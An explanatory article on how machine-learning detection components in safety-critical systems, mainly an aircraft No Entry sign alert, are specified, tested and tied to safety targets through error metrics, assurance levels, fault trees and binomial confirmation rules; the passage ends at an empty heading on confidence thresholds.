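# Machine-learning detection and estimation functions in safety-critical systems and how their performance is verified

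## What detection and estimation components do

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, train brakes, collision avoidance in cars and radiation therapy machines as examples. Engineers have traditionally built such systems from sensors, hand-written control logic and actuators (brakes, valves, motors). More recently, they have started to use machine learning (ML) for the sensing, mostly because nobody knows how to write explicit rules for finding a pedestrian in a grid of pixels. An ML model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are fitted automatically to examples.

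Some of these models detect things, such as a runway sign or another aircraft. Others estimate a quantity, such as a distance or a patient's risk. Either kind of output can cause harm only through what the rest of the system, or the person reading the display, does with it.

### From the camera to the warning

A detection system on an aircraft can warn the crew of No Entry signs during taxiing. These signs mark areas that aircraft must not enter, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) analysed such a system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai (2025) revised both the design and the analysis in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The crew remain responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is a backup for when they are distracted.

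A forward-facing camera on the aircraft produces a video signal, which pre-processing turns into a sequence of still images resembling those the model learned from. Pai does not describe the operations, but *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes them for a similar system that finds other aircraft in flight. In that system, ordinary software blanks out the aircraft's own structure in each 12-megapixel picture, rescales the colour channels to a fixed mean and spread, and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels because the hardware has limited memory.

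In both systems, the image then goes to a convolutional neural network, a model that passes it through many layers of small learned filters. For each image, the sign detector returns either a detection, with a box around the sign, or nothing.

Post-processing combines the responses to several images. Pai's version takes twelve consecutive responses and confirms a sign if at least six are detections, in any order. A braking controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert to the flight warning system, which announces it in the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes directly, but Pai leaves this function out of the analysis.

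Engineers treat the trained model and the pre-processing and post-processing it needs as a single part of the system, called the ML component. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, draws the same boundary in its 2024 guidance but calls the part an "AI/ML constituent". The boundary is partly a matter of choice. In the 2024 braking study, the confirmation step belonged to the braking controller, so the component produced one output per image. Pai moves the step inside the component, which then produces one output per encounter. An encounter is one occasion on which a sign is present and the system must detect it. Anyone comparing two published error rates has to check whether each is per image or per encounter.

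The same chain exists in other fields. A pedestrian detector can provide input to a car's emergency brakes. A model that processes images from a train's forward-facing camera can detect people or obstacles on the track and alert the driver. A medical model can estimate a patient's risk of a disease from a scan and the patient's records, and a doctor then uses that estimate to decide on treatment.

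A detection component reports whether something is present and usually where, while an estimation component outputs a quantity. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies a camera-based network that guides an uncrewed aircraft down the middle of a runway. This is an estimation task because steering requires the aircraft's distance from the centerline, which a yes-or-no output would not provide.

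Many systems both detect and estimate. The traffic system that Cima and colleagues describe classifies each aircraft it finds as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and estimates its time to collision in seconds and its relative position and size in metres. It labels each of these outputs as measured or extrapolated, because the tracking software extrapolates when the network finds nothing in an image. Even a pure detector does a little estimation, since the corner coordinates of its bounding box can be more or less wrong.

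### How an output can be wrong

- A miss (a false negative) is a failure to report something that is present. The aircraft rolls towards the sign and the cockpit stays quiet.
- A false alarm (a false positive) is a report of something that is not present. In a system that only advises, it costs the crew some attention and, after enough repetitions, their trust. If the system brakes automatically, the same error stops an aircraft on a busy taxiway.
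- With a wrong class, the component finds the object but names it wrongly, taking one kind of sign for another.
- With a wrong location, the box sits off to one side or is the wrong size. This matters most where a later stage calculates a distance or a track from the box.
- A biased estimate errs mostly in one direction. A time to collision that is always two seconds too long takes two seconds away from the pilot, while one that is always too short is mainly a nuisance.
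- A rare large error can hide in an estimator that is excellent nearly all the time.
- A late answer may be correct and still useless. Pai's figures are a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), three seconds for the pilot to react, braking at 6 metres per second squared, and detection from at most 85 metres. Reaction uses up 46 metres and braking another 20. If the aircraft has to stop by the sign, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the component to collect its images and confirm.
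- A confident answer on an unsuitable input is an ordinary-looking output for an image the model has no basis for judging, such as one from a fogged lens or one showing an object absent from all its training examples.

All of these can happen while all the equipment is working. A failed camera also prevents the alert, but that is a hardware fault, which conventional reliability engineering can handle. The earlier study treated a missing alert as equivalent to loss of the alert function. Pai objects that an alert can fail to appear while the braking system and the flight warning system are both running normally.

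Errors arise partly from the signal and partly from the learning. A distant sign in rain may be ambiguous to anybody. The National Academies attribute other errors to gaps in the training examples, the tendency of learning methods to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, mistakes in human labelling, and accidental correlations. As an example of an accidental correlation, they describe a model for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A bear on grass would be an unsuitable input for that model, and the output might not show this.

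Most networks attach a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each answer. In one sample output from Cima and colleagues, the network assigns 0.45 to fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 to rotorcraft and 0.1 to no object, which indicates that an object is probably present but doesn't favour either type. Training alone does not guarantee that these values are accurate probabilities, so that nine out of ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and this has to be checked separately. The developer also has to choose the confidence above which an output counts as a detection. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

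### Training data, test data and the basic measures

The models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. People label a large set of examples, typically by drawing a box around each object in an image and naming it. A learning algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The label serves as ground truth, the answer treated as correct when scoring an output, although labellers make mistakes.

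Developers divide the labelled data into three sets. The algorithm is fitted to the training set. Developers then compare versions of the model, with different designs or settings, on the validation set and keep the one that does best. (Safety engineers also use "validation" to mean checking that a system is fit for its purpose.) The test set is held back until the end, when developers use it to measure the finished model's performance. The separation matters because a model can fit its training examples very closely and do much worse on new ones. The difference between its error on the data it was built with and its expected error in use is called the generalisation gap. Cima and colleagues allow developers to try more than one model on the test set, under careful control. If a developer tries twenty models and picks the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck, and the developer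 can no longer use the test set to measure how much.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a sign detector built from two different networks, each with images from a different flight simulator. Using separate simulators keeps the data apart but does not make it realistic. A good score on such a test set measures performance on simulated scenes and does not establish how well the detector would perform on a real taxiway.

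Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a No Entry sign, and the model gives these (invented) results:

| | Model reports a sign | Model reports no sign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No sign present | 8 | 792 | 800 |

Recall is the share of signs that the model finds, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. Because the table counts single images, this is a per-frame miss rate. The share of signs that go unannounced may differ, because each encounter with a sign supplies many frames. That share depends on the confirmation rule and on whether the missed frames tend to be consecutive.

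Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 180 out of 188, or 96%. It depends heavily on how common signs are in the test set. If the same model runs on 20,000 images, of which 200 again contain a sign, and still raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, it produces 198 false alarms and 180 correct reports. Precision then falls to 48%. Overall accuracy, the share of all images that the model gets right, is an even worse guide, because a model that never reports a sign would score 99% on the larger set.

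The usual measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels out of a combined 12,000, for an IoU of 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33. A tester normally compares the model's box with the labelled one and counts a detection only if the IoU reaches a set minimum, so the same model can have a lower recall under a stricter minimum.

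Dmitriev and colleagues also use IoU at runtime to compare the boxes from their two networks. A monitor withholds the output if the IoU is below 0.32, so it accepts boxes of equal size that are up to about half a width apart. They chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This is a reasonable way to tune a monitor, but it does not show that a box half a width out of position is harmless.

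The simplest measure for estimates is the mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction. Models that err in very different ways can have the same mean absolute error. If one model always puts the sign 2 metres too far away, and another is exact 99 times out of 100 and wrong by 200 metres the other time, both have a mean absolute error of 2 metres. The mean squared error, which averages the squared errors, differs between them (4 against 400 square metres), but it does not show that the first model always errs in the same direction.

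### Hazard severity, safety targets and assurance levels

Whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a miss. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They list a system's hazards, grade each by its worst credible effect, and require more severe hazards to be rarer. Aviation uses five grades: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, ties probability to severity in this way.

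Each grade sets a safety target and an assurance level. The safety target is the highest acceptable probability of the harmful event per hour, flight or demand. For certain vertical take-off aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness cites European targets of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure and one in 1,000 for a minor one. The assurance level determines how rigorous the development work must be. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes the aviation scale, which runs from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no safety effect. Many other industries use safety integrity levels, which run the opposite way, from 1 for the least critical to 4 for the most. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a possible level 1 system and electronic flight controls as level 4.

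A component's grade depends on how it is used, not on the model inside it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses of the same kind of sign detector. If it only shows signs to a pilot who is already looking out of the window, level D is enough. If it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, they assign level C, and if it steers an aircraft that taxis by itself, they assign level B or A. A failure of Pai's warning system counts as minor because the pilot is the main protection, so the safety target is a failure probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai derives a 10% limit on the per-frame miss rate from the sign detector's share of this target.

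For conventional aircraft software, engineers apply only the assurance level and reserve numerical failure-probability targets for hardware. Pai expects regulators to require both for ML components, which are largely software.

A performance figure such as a miss rate should come with the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which the ML component is meant to work, such as airports, weather, times of day and viewing distances. Dmitriev and colleagues specify images from three US airports at distances of 10 to 16 metres, so a miss rate measured on their data would not apply to a sign that Pai's system has to detect from 85 metres away.

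## Why statistical accuracy is harder to verify than fixed logic

The sign warning system combines ordinary logic, such as a rule to warn the crew if the component confirms a sign within 85 metres, with a network that finds the sign in the image. Both always give the same output for the same input, but an engineer can check the rule completely and can only estimate how often the network is right.

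### Checking the distance rule

The rule uses the 85-metre detection distance from Pai's system and takes one line of code, which sends the alert if a confirmed sign is no farther away than that. Aviation developers verify such code under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software. For each written requirement, they record which code implements it and which tests check it. This record, called traceability, lets an assessor start from a requirement and find its code, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it.

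The tester then chooses inputs around the boundary. With a confirmed sign, the alert should appear at 84.9 and 85.0 metres but not at 85.1. Without one, it should never appear. A few tests are enough because the code treats all distances below 85 metres alike, so a pass at 50 metres is good evidence for 49.

A tester can even check the confirmation step exhaustively, because twelve yes-or-no responses can form only 4,096 patterns. The 2,510 patterns with at least six detections should produce a confirmation, and the other 1,586 should not. The FAA's guidance describes exhaustive tests and direct inspection as suitable for simple systems that perform a limited number of functions.

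Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies to level A software and requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The distance rule needs three tests: a confirmed sign at 50 metres (alert), no confirmed sign at 50 metres (no alert) and a confirmed sign at 100 metres (no alert).

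Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that MC/DC makes testing thorough and can also expose problems in the requirements and the code. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. If no test reaches a line, the requirements may lack detail, or the line may belong to a function that nobody asked for.

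An engineer can also prove the rule correct, because it has only two conditions and reasoning through their four combinations covers every possible distance.

### Repeating the steps on the network

First, nobody can completely specify a task such as "detect a No Entry sign" in terms of pixel values, even though the instruction is clear to a person. The National Academies make the same point about specifying that an image contains a car. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, and they always leave most of it out. The traffic detection system described earlier uses 512-by-512 tiles. With 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible tiles of that size has about 1.9 million digits.

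Developers can write requirements for the data instead. For their runway sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues list the airports, weather, times of day, distances, camera heights and sideways offsets that the images must include, which allow 1,296 combinations. They also tag each data file so that an assessor can trace it to its requirement. This restores traceability from the requirements to the data, but it does not specify what the network should output for an image outside the dataset.

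Traceability ends at the data. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map weight values to particular functions. They considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits for simple parameters. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, which they judge impossible for a large network.

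They nevertheless find a way to satisfy the standard at level D by classifying the trained network as low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for those requirements. This is useful to a developer of an advisory system, but the network remains as hard to inspect as before, and the approach works because the standard requires less at that level. Rushby counts 28 objectives at level D in the previous edition, against 57 at level C and 66 at level A.

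Dmitriev and colleagues apply the same approach to their level C sign classifier, arguing that each of its two dissimilar networks needs only level D treatment. A regulator may not agree, since Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA does not allow a lower level simply because an ML component is part of a larger system.

Each test of a machine-learning function is also weaker evidence than a test of fixed logic. In fixed logic, a pass at 50 metres supports a pass at 49 because both distances follow the same branch of the code. Images can't be grouped this way, because two pictures of the same sign taken a tenth of a second apart can differ in nearly every pixel, and nothing in the code guarantees the same answer for both. The tester has to assume a kind of smoothness, where an image "between" two training examples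 gets an answer between theirs. The National Academies note that safety depends on this assumption and that some ML algorithms have inherent difficulty satisfying it.

Researchers also cannot prove the network correct without a specification, and no formula defines "contains a sign". They can prove narrower properties, for example that certain small pixel changes leave an answer unchanged, but the methods do not scale to large networks.

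### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Structural coverage, by contrast, fails because it is too easy to achieve. A network's code consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, with very few branches, so the same lines run for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. An untrained network with random weights would get the same score, because it runs the same code.

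Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) uses neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its calculating units) that at least one test input activates. *DeepXplore* ran ten random inputs through each of several networks and found that code coverage reached 100% in all of them, while neuron coverage stayed below 34%.

Neuron coverage can also be easy to satisfy, although it looked like a more demanding standard. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. The paper's own tests reached 100% with two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and it found that failures could still turn up after full coverage. The results vary partly because networks differ and partly because testers can choose how large an output counts as activation.

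One finer measure divides the range of values that each neuron takes during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called surprise adequacy, compares the pattern of activations for a test input with the patterns from the training set. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) evaluates six measures, including an adaptation of MC/DC, on several image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding taxiing aircraft.

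Coverage measures can help a tester find internal activity that no test image produces. They are much less useful as evidence that the network works. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues give a likely reason in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). A variable in a program has a clear meaning, such as the distance to a sign, but a neuron does not. Exercising every neuron may therefore have little to do with the property under test.

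Unwanted functions are also hard to find in a network. In ordinary code, an unwanted function may show up as a line that no requirement-based test reaches. An unwanted behavior in a network, such as using snow to identify bears in the earlier example, is encoded in the same weights as the useful behavior, so full coverage would not reveal it.

### A claim about a population of images

This leaves testing on many images, which changes what an engineer can claim. The claim for the rule is that it always warns within 85 metres of a confirmed sign, whereas the claim for the network is that, of the images aircraft will encounter that contain a sign, it misses at most 10%. Most of those images do not exist yet, so the test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different miss rate. Pai accounts for this by limiting the measured miss rate to 10%, although the safety target would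 permit 12.4% in use.

A failed test also means something different for a network than for a fixed rule. If the rule fails at 84.9 metres, it has a bug, which the programmer fixes. One missed image in a thousand adds to the network's error count but does not show that the network violates its requirement, though the miss may deserve investigation, particularly if it resembles other misses.

The tester also cannot calculate the expected answer for an image, as they can for the rule by applying arithmetic to the requirement. The expected answer for an image is a label assigned by a person, and Bensalem and colleagues note that two people may label the same image differently. A network's score therefore always measures its agreement with the labels.

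The effects of a change are also harder to contain. If a programmer changes 85 metres to 90, the traceability records show which tests to repeat, and the confirmation step stays the same. If a developer retrains the network with a few hundred extra images of fog, the learning algorithm can adjust every weight, so any answer may change, including those for clear days. Because nobody can trace particular weights to particular conditions, the tester cannot assume the old results still hold and has to measure performance again.

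### Where the probability comes from

It may seem odd to give a failure probability to a network that contains no randomness. Pai accepts that a trained network whose parameters no longer change is deterministic. It is also systematic: if it gives a wrong answer for an image, it will give the same wrong answer whenever that exact image recurs. The probability comes from the images. Nobody knows which ones the camera will produce next, but some are more common than others. Pai defines the model's probability of failure as:

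P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term e(x) is 1 if the model's answer for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Training fixes e(x), and the operating environment determines P(x).

The following invented figures show the effect for images containing a sign. The images are grouped by condition, and the mix within each group is assumed to be the same at both airports.

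| Condition | Share of images the network misses | Share of images at airport A | Share of images at airport B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| Rain | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Low sun | 40% | 8% | 10% |
| Fog | 60% | 2% | 25% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **7.8%** | **22.3%** |

The same network meets a 10% limit on its miss rate at airport A but is far above the limit at airport B, because B has more fog. The miss rate therefore depends on both the network and its environment, so Pai treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key part of defining the ODD.

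Because the network is deterministic, running one image through it a thousand times provides no more evidence about its accuracy than running it once. Its errors are also systematic, so they can cluster. If the network misses a particular sign in low evening sun, it will probably miss it again on the next sunny evening, even if its average accuracy over all airports is excellent.

Bensalem and colleagues use the same sum and note that it equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. This is the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act.

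### Conventional software can be wrong too

The comparison so far has favoured the distance rule, which can pass every test and still be unsafe. If a slippery taxiway halves the braking that Pai assumes, the stopping distance, including the pilot's reaction, rises from 66 metres to 86, so a warning at 85 metres comes too late. The fault is in the requirement, which the code implements correctly. According to Rushby, most software errors are due to incorrect requirements.

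Conventional software also depends on somebody having thought of the right conditions, and checking code against a requirement cannot establish that they did. The rule's one advantage here is that a reviewer can read the number 85, ask where it came from and repeat the calculation for a wet surface. A reviewer who reads a network's weights finds nothing similar to challenge.

Aviation handles development errors through assurance levels. In a response to comments on a proposed rule, EASA explains that the safety objective for these errors translates into a level of confidence in the development process. If regulators accept confidence in the process instead of a measured failure rate for ordinary software, it is fair to ask why they should not do the same for a neural network.

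Rushby examines why the approach makes sense even for ordinary software. Safety targets are failure rates, but the assurance levels ask for evidence of correctness, and the higher levels mainly ask for more of it. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby's explanation, which draws on earlier work by Littlewood and others, is that the evidence supports a claim of possible perfection. Perfect software, in this sense, never causes a safety failure however long it operates. The probability of failure on a demand is then the product of two numbers:

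P(failure) = P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

More rigorous development reduces the probability that the software is imperfect. If an assessor can justify 99.9% confidence that the software is perfect, the probability of failure is at most one in 1,000, even if an imperfect version would fail every time.

This argument does not apply to the sign detector. Bensalem and colleagues consider it unlikely that an ML model for any real-world application is perfect, or even possibly perfect, because failures are too easy to find. Pai's requirement already allows the network to miss one image in ten. The first number is therefore 1, and the result depends on the second, which has to be measured. Careful data collection and independent testing make that measurement more believable, but they do not replace it.

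The official definitions differ in the same way. The FAA defines development assurance as work showing that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of the ML counterpart, learning assurance. It covers errors in the learning process but also requires the component to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and to generalise sufficiently.

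Engineers also measure failure probabilities for ordinary software, although this practice is contested. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the claim that software failures occur randomly and that engineers can predict them with the statistics used for hardware. Much of the argument concerns the Bernoulli process, a model in which each demand on the software has the same probability of failure and the outcomes are independent. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples do not meet the model's conditions.

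Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that statistical testing before service cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates required of some aircraft systems. They reject the wider objection to statistical testing, citing the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its failure rate had to be no more than one in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They also point out that defending aviation's process-based approach by its long service record is itself a statistical argument.

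The Sizewell example is encouraging for ML because many detection components have similarly modest targets. But its conditions were unusually favourable, because demands on a reactor protection system may be a year apart and their outcomes can reasonably be treated as independent. That assumption is not reasonable for a detector processing twelve consecutive pictures of the same sign.

Some networks do have a complete specification. Collins Aerospace developed a pilot advisory function that recommends cruising altitudes, using a compact neural network in place of a computationally intensive algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance at level D. Testers of such a network can use the original algorithm to calculate the expected answer for as many inputs as time allows, without human labelling. This removes the problems of a missing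 specification and uncertain labels, although the weights are still unreadable.

The difficulty thus comes more from the task than from the use of a neural network, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every picture of a taxiway. For conventional logic, a measured failure rate can supplement an argument that each part meets its requirement. There is no such argument for the sign detector, so its verification depends mainly on the measured failure rate and on how well the test images represent those it will receive in use.

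## Turning a safety target into limits on misses and false alarms

The warning system for No Entry signs may fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and its network may miss the sign in at most 10% of test images. Pai derives the second number from the first by dividing the target among the possible causes of a failed alert, working out how many images the component has time to use, and calculating how many of those it may get wrong. Pai did this because EASA had not explained in its 2024 guidance how to get from a safety target to a performance requirement. EASA (2026) has since released a further issue of that guidance for comment.

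### Dividing the target among the causes

Engineers divide a safety target with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into the failures that could cause it. Pai's tree starts from a malfunction of the alert, where the crew get no warning when they need one or get one for no reason. Its causes are a malfunction of the flight warning system's indication, a malfunction of the braking controller, and random hardware failures elsewhere. The braking controller malfunctions if, for example, the ML component fails to confirm a sign or confirms one that isn't there.

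Any one of these failures can spoil the alert, because the system is a single chain with no backup. When the failure probabilities are small, the chance of a spoiled alert is very nearly their sum, which has to stay within the target. Pai keeps the budgets from the original study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allow the component 4 failures in 10,000 flights. The average flight lasts four hours, and for flights of that length the overall target permits 4 malfunctions in 1,000, so the component gets a tenth of the total. That share is a judgement about which parts of the system can do better. Changing it would change the later numbers but not the method.

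An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average and could miss either one, so halving the budget gives a limit of 2 misses in 10,000. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per encounter. At an airport where the usual route passes six signs, the same budget would allow only 0.7 misses in 10,000 encounters.

Fault trees in aviation normally contain only hardware failures, but Pai adds the network's errors because they too have a probability. A second, different detector would allow looser limits on each detector, provided the two did not tend to miss the same signs.

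### Time for twelve images

At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up 66 of the 85 metres. The remaining 19 metres take 1.2 seconds to cover. In both Pai and the original study, the component receives twelve images in that time, or about ten a second.

This number depends heavily on the assumptions. At 20 knots, the component would have 4.4 seconds and could collect more than 40 images. If haze cut the detection distance from 85 metres to 75, the component would have only 0.6 seconds when the aircraft was taxiing fast, enough for five or six images. A rule that needs six detections could then confirm the sign in time only if the component collected six images and the network detected the sign in all of them.

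The calculation also determines the distances at which the 10% limit applies. The twelve images are taken between 85 and 66 metres from the sign, where it looks smallest. A tester who averages over the whole approach, including easy images from 20 metres, will understate the miss rate at those distances.

### Six detections out of twelve

The component confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images give a detection, so it fails if seven or more are misses. Let p be the per-frame miss rate. If every image has the same chance of a miss, and a miss in one image has no bearing on the others, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

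P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. C(12, 7) is 792, so with p = 0.1 the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047. Eight misses add 0.000003, and the remaining terms add almost nothing. The total is 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit.

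With p = 0.124, the formula gives 0.0002, which just meets the limit. Pai's 12.4% ceiling in use comes from this calculation, and the 10% limit in testing leaves a margin below it. The original study used the Poisson distribution instead and allowed a miss rate of up to 19% with five detections required. By the binomial formula, that combination would fail on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

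The per-frame limit changes little with the target. If the target were ten times stricter, at 2 missed signs in 100,000, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to 8.7%. At a per-frame miss rate of 2%, the formula predicts that the component will miss about one sign in a billion, a figure otherwise associated with limits on catastrophic failures. Such a network is unlikely to reach that level just by using twelve frames. The formula gives this result only because it treats the misses as independent.

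### When the misses come together

Twelve pictures taken within the same 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. Glare that hides the sign in the first picture probably hides it in the second too.

Suppose a detector misses every frame in 1% of encounters, perhaps because those signs are faded, and misses 1% of frames in all the others. Its per-frame miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, well below the 10% limit. But it fails to confirm about 1% of signs, fifty times the target, whereas the binomial formula gives one in a billion for the same 2% miss rate. At two signs per flight, the detector would miss about one sign every 50 flights, while the budget allows one every 2,500.

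The same can happen without total failure. The network in the earlier airport example passed at airport A with an average miss rate of 7.8%. If its misses are independent within each kind of weather, it fails to confirm 16% of signs in low sun and 67% in fog. If encounters also have the same weather mix as the images, it misses 2.6% of signs overall, which is 130 times the limit.

Pai accepts that consecutive images are not independent, but replies that the formula is meant for setting requirements and should not be used to verify them. Verification has to use realistic, correlated sequences and check every requirement on the list. The first requirement limits the probability of failing to confirm a sign to 2 in 10,000, and the detector with the faded signs would not meet it.

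The reply is sound, but it makes the 10% limit less important. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong, so a network that meets all the requirements will meet the target. That conclusion holds only because the target is itself one of the requirements. The per-frame limit is not sufficient on its own, as the faded signs show. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a network that missed exactly every second image would have a 50% miss rate and still confirm every sign. The limit is best seen as a design goal that developers can measure early and with little effort.

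The encounter-level requirement is the one that protects the aircraft. Testing it takes more images, because twelve images of one sign count as only one encounter. Pai's sample-size calculation, which gives a minimum of 26,393 independent images, applies to the per-frame error.

Pai also limits the share of misses within a group of twelve to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses in twelve exceed this limit, and by the binomial formula a network with a 10% miss rate produces three or more in one group out of nine. The limit therefore can't sensibly apply to every encounter, but a network that exceeds it in much more than one group in nine probably has clustered misses.

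### Writing the sequence into the requirement

A requirement can also deal with clustering directly. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, consider a self-driving car that has to stop if somebody is crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, and in a sequence of images it must not miss anyone in more than one frame out of five. They allow the occasional miss because the car's computing power is limited and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. (The 50 metres is what a car covers in three seconds at 60 km/h. With the steady braking they assume, it would stop in 25, so the figure errs on the safe side.)

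If the rule applies to any five consecutive frames, it forbids two misses in any such group, which a 20% limit on the average miss rate would allow. Even a network that missed 10% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, would break the rule in about 8% of five-frame groups. Gauerhof and colleagues could not run the detector on sequences, so they reported miss rates for single images instead of testing the requirement.

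Another approach is to set a deadline for detection. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logical formulas, to handle probabilities. One of its industrial examples requires a system to detect a runway incursion with a probability above 0.99 at the next time step. A second requires detection before the aircraft reaches an unsafe separation distance, which is much closer to what the crew need. The second example writes the probability as "0.99%", presumably a slip for 0.99. Read literally, it would accept a detector that missed 99 incursions out of 100, and translating the requirement into logic would preserve the mistake.

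### How rare false alarms have to be

Pai's requirements cover only encounters with a real sign and assume that the scene contains nothing else the network could mistake for one. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. The fault tree's budget covers both false confirmations and missed signs, but the calculation allocates all of it to misses. If half were allocated to false confirmations, the limit on missed signs would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the permitted per-frame miss rate would fall from 12.4% to about 11%.

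That is a small change. False alarms are a larger difficulty because they have far more opportunities to occur. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, but its camera produces images continuously. The camera that Gauerhof and colleagues specify records 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. Even one false alarm per 100,000 frames would mean about one an hour before any filtering. The invented detector in the first section raised a false alarm on 1% of images without a sign, which would be 1,080 an hour.

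The confirmation rule removes most isolated false alarms. If that detector's false alarms were independent, the chance of six in a group of twelve would be about one in a billion. But false alarms cluster too, because an advertisement that resembles a No Entry sign stays in view for many frames. The next table assumes that such a look-alike triggers a detection in 30% of images, that the network misses real signs in 10%, and, for simplicity, that the images within each encounter are independent.

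| Detections required out of 12 | Real signs not confirmed, per 10,000 | Look-alikes confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.002 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 7 | 5.4 | 4% |
| 8 | 43 | 1% |

With a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, six is the strictest rule this network can use, and it still confirms one look-alike in eight. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the system does after a confirmation and on how many look-alikes stand beside the taxiways, which the developer has to find out.

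*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats labelling a red traffic light green as a safety-critical error, and labelling a green light red as one that affects only performance. But an unnecessary stop can be harmless on an empty street and cause a crash on a motorway. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a car on a motorway that correctly detects a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the junction, but puts it in the wrong place and stops abruptly on the main carriageway. If the component can trigger braking, false alarms need their own branch of the fault tree and their own numerical limit.

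### Choosing a confidence threshold

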